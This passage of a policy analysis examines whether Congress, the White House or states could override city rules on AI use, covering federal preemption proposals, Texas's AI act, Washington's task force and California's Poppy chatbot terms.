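How likely Congress is to step in depends mostly on whether a rule covers private companies, as New York City's Local Law 144 does, or only a government's own staff and purchases. AI companies object to following different rules in every state, but the form that Centralia's staff must sign places no requirements on those companies.

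### What Congress and the White House have proposed

Congress has considered overriding state AI laws several times but has not done so. In November 2025, Republican lawmakers were again promoting language to block states from enforcing such laws (Quinlan, 2025). The following month, Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, said the Republican-led Congress had already rejected the idea twice, Government Technology reported.

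On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" (Federal Register, 2025). The order directs the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directs federal agencies to consider withholding some grants from states whose laws conflict with the order, and two White House advisers to draft a bill that would preempt those laws. The bill must not preempt otherwise lawful state laws on certain subjects, including "State government procurement and use of AI".

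That exemption limits only what the advisers may propose, so it doesn't restrict Congress, the lawsuits or the grant conditions. It also leaves out cities and counties, so a law like Arkansas's Act 848, which requires local governments to adopt AI policies, might not qualify. A city's own staff policy is at little risk either way, because the order targets state laws.

Lieu correctly argued that an executive order can't preempt state authority, but the order mostly avoids this problem by working through courts, grants and Congress. It hasn't stopped the states so far, and six months later they were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

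In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the draft covers state laws on AI development, which suggests rules for companies that build AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft would also require audits of leading AI companies twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

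Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have since been negotiating a bill that would cover only the most advanced models. It would require developers to design against catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The senators had not published a text by mid-September, so it's unclear which state laws the bill would override.

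Later that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to act on these issues before the November elections. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the election result could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state rules. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general override of state AI laws, and none of these proposals appears to address how city employees use AI.

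### Staff rules and purchasing rules

Congress would also struggle to override staff rules directly. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't give orders to state legislatures, and that preemption works by regulating private parties. A federal law that only told cities what their employees may type into Copilot would probably face a strong challenge. Congress can still attach conditions to grants or pass a general law covering both public and private employers, as it did with the minimum wage.

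Purchasing rules are more vulnerable to being overridden because they put demands on companies. Two Supreme Court cases on labor law suggest which rules might survive. In 1986 the court ruled against a Wisconsin law that stopped the state from buying from firms that had repeatedly violated federal labor law, because the state was using its purchases to punish them. In 1993 it allowed a Massachusetts agency to set labor terms for a construction project the agency was paying for. A city that requires bias testing of a chatbot it is buying resembles the Massachusetts agency. If the city refused to buy anything from a company because of how the company treats its other customers, it would be more like Wisconsin.

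California may test this line. In March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to explore stronger standards for AI companies that want state contracts (Office of the Governor of California, *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order*, 2026). Requiring the product to meet privacy and security standards should be safe. The order also calls for companies to demonstrate "responsible policies", which is riskier if it covers work they do for anyone else.

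| Type of city rule | Example | Can the state override it? | Would the federal proposals reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff rules | Centralia's signed form | Usually | Very unlikely |
| Terms for vendors | GovAI Coalition's Vendor Agreement | Usually | Possibly, if a court treats the terms as regulation |
| Rules for private companies | New York City's Local Law 144 | Usually | Depends on the wording, since this law covers employers that use AI and the House draft concerns AI development |

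### Texas and its cities

States have much more power than Congress to override local AI policies. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, mostly regulates companies, but it also bars governments from using AI for social scoring and requires them to disclose when people are dealing with an AI system. Some limits therefore apply even in towns without an AI policy.

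The act also overrides local ordinances, resolutions and rules on the use of AI systems. Read literally, this could cover Austin's 2025 resolution, which goes well beyond the state law. For example, under its "no displacement without consultation" policy, the city can't let AI significantly alter existing job classifications without prior notice and consultation, Smart Cities Dive reported.

Texas cities don't seem to read the act that way. Nine days before the act took effect, Austin's staff reported on how they were carrying out the resolution, and Arlington's council adopted its AI policy by resolution five months after the act took effect. The cities have a reasonable argument, because Texas courts expect the legislature to use "unmistakable clarity" when it limits a home-rule city's powers. The argument would be stronger if the act regulated only companies. No court appears to have decided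 the question, so Austin's employees can't be sure their protections would survive a challenge.

### Orders to local governments

A state can also require local governments to write AI policies, but almost none of Arkansas's 75 counties had written one by May 2026. The counties already had a template, so drafting was probably not the main obstacle. Even full compliance might achieve little, since a county could adopt the template without training anyone to follow it.

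Washington State has imposed narrower duties, such as requiring agencies to give chatbot users a notice from February 2027. The state's AI Task Force seemed likely to propose more. Sanford reported that Yuki Ishizuka, a task force member and policy analyst in the attorney general's office, said in August 2025 that the group's next two reports would both include recommendations on local government and AI.

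Washington's AI task force published its final report on 1 July 2026. It made eleven recommendations, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General (2026), and the legislature has enacted four of them in whole or in part. A lobbyist's summary, *Washington State AI Task Force Final Report* (Brewer, 2026), lists all eleven, and none is specifically about how city and county employees use generative AI. The recommendation that police disclose their use of AI affects local governments most directly, but the legislature enacted it only for license plate readers.

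The task force came close to recommending statewide guidelines for generative AI. The proposal would also have required six months' notice to unions. Members discussed whether the guidelines should cover cities and counties, and whether they should be mandatory or advisory, according to Citizen Portal's *Task force weighs 6‑month labor notice for state AI use* (2026), an AI-written summary of the 10 April meeting.

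The proposal failed two weeks later by eight votes to nine, after members raised concerns about cost and the burden on agencies, according to Citizen Portal's *AI task force backs standing advisory body* (2026). The main objections were to the notice period, so the guidelines might have passed without it. The task force recommended a permanent advisory body on AI, which could return to the subject, but Brewer found no bill to create it as of August.

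### Poppy, the chatbot California offers its cities

A state can also help local governments without imposing requirements on them. California's Poppy is a digital assistant that gives government staff access to several companies' language models. Cities, counties and districts can choose to subscribe under the California Department of Technology's *Terms of Service for Poppy*.

The terms avoid several problems with consumer tools. The department promises not to train models on a city's content, and the city owns the output as far as the law allows. The department can change the terms on its own only if the law requires it and the change doesn't materially harm the customer. Most generative AI vendors can change theirs at any time.

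In return, the city must accept the state's rules and add them to its own policies where they apply. Staff may not enter criminal justice information, federal tax information, protected health information or sensitive personal information. Poppy is therefore of little use for a clinic's patient records, which San Francisco allows in Copilot Chat with departmental approval. The state keeps prompts and outputs for 90 days unless the two sides agree to a longer period. If a city leaves, the state may delete everything within 15 days, so the city has to export its records first.

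The terms on public records are harder to accept. If someone asks the state for a city's Poppy chats, the department may release or withhold them in its "sole discretion", and it only has to make a reasonable effort to tell the city first. If the request leads to a lawsuit, the city pays the state's litigation costs, and the usual cap on each side's liability, 12 months' fees, doesn't apply. A city attorney might reasonably tell colleagues not to discuss legal strategy in Poppy, because a state official could decide whether a reporter gets the conversation.

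A city can refuse these terms or leave with 30 days' notice, which it can't do with a statute. But a small city without the money or staff to negotiate its own contract may not have a better option.

States could share training and vendor checks too. Under WaTech's policy, state agencies must give new employees basic AI training within 60 days and repeat it every year. The course must cover automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. The state could open an online version to city staff at little cost. Vendors of high-risk generative AI systems must also certify to state agencies that they manage AI risks in line with the federal AI Risk Management Framework. A town could ask vendors for the same certification, which would help if its only IT employee had to judge the product.

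### What central direction adds and costs

Some local officials want more direction. Sanford quoted Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, as saying the issues were "above any one city's IT department or policies". Sanford also cited a national survey of 300 state and local IT directors, in which nearly 80% were concerned about a lack of clear regulations on AI use.

One difficulty is that governments at different levels use AI for different things. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) compared 30 cases and found that federal agencies mostly used AI for control, such as surveillance and enforcement, while cities mostly used it to run services and deal with residents. State uses were mixed and included deciding who could get welfare or health services. A federal rule designed for fraud detection would probably be a poor fit for a city clerk using AI to draft emails.

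The study covers all kinds of AI, and its cases were not meant to be representative. City police departments can also use AI in ways that resemble federal enforcement. The findings therefore support having separate rules for AI used for control and AI used in routine services more than they support leaving everything to cities.

British councils show how national guidance can work in practice. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 people involved in public sector AI, held between June and August 2025. One of the national government's published guides told civil servants never to put sensitive or personal data into generative AI tools. Interviewees reported that council staff were nonetheless pasting internal case notes into ChatGPT. One described an AI policy as "long winded" and "buried somewhere".

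These guides were mainly for civil servants, who don't include council staff, so the problems don't show what a binding national rule would do. The councils' own rules varied widely. In a 2025 consultation by the Local Government Association, which represents councils, 3% of the councils that responded banned generative AI on council devices, while others allowed it with or without limits.

That variation matters less than differences in what councils can carry out. One interviewee said best practice was "only for councils with a certain amount of capacity". Only 2% of local public sector staff had a digital or data background, compared with 6% across the British public sector.

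Interviewees were more positive about data protection impact assessments, which require an organization to assess the risks to personal data before it starts a project. They wanted national government to design and enforce such frameworks consistently, and councils to train together and learn from each other's projects. Some favored a national AI system built for public needs, but others worried about political bias in a government-controlled system.

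Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, and the researchers found some participants through their own contacts. Many of the interviews concerned services for children with special educational needs, where the data is unusually sensitive. Still, the interviews suggest that small American cities would gain more from a shared tool or a short checklist than from another set of principles. A single national rulebook would fit less well in the United States, where public records law differs from state to state.

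Central rules can also spread mistakes. If Washington had made its 2023 labelling guidelines binding on cities, staff in every city would have had to publish their exact prompts, and Everett could not have drafted a simpler rule. States can reasonably require the simplest protections now, such as telling residents when they are talking to a chatbot, but should let cities try different email labels until there is evidence of which ones residents find useful.
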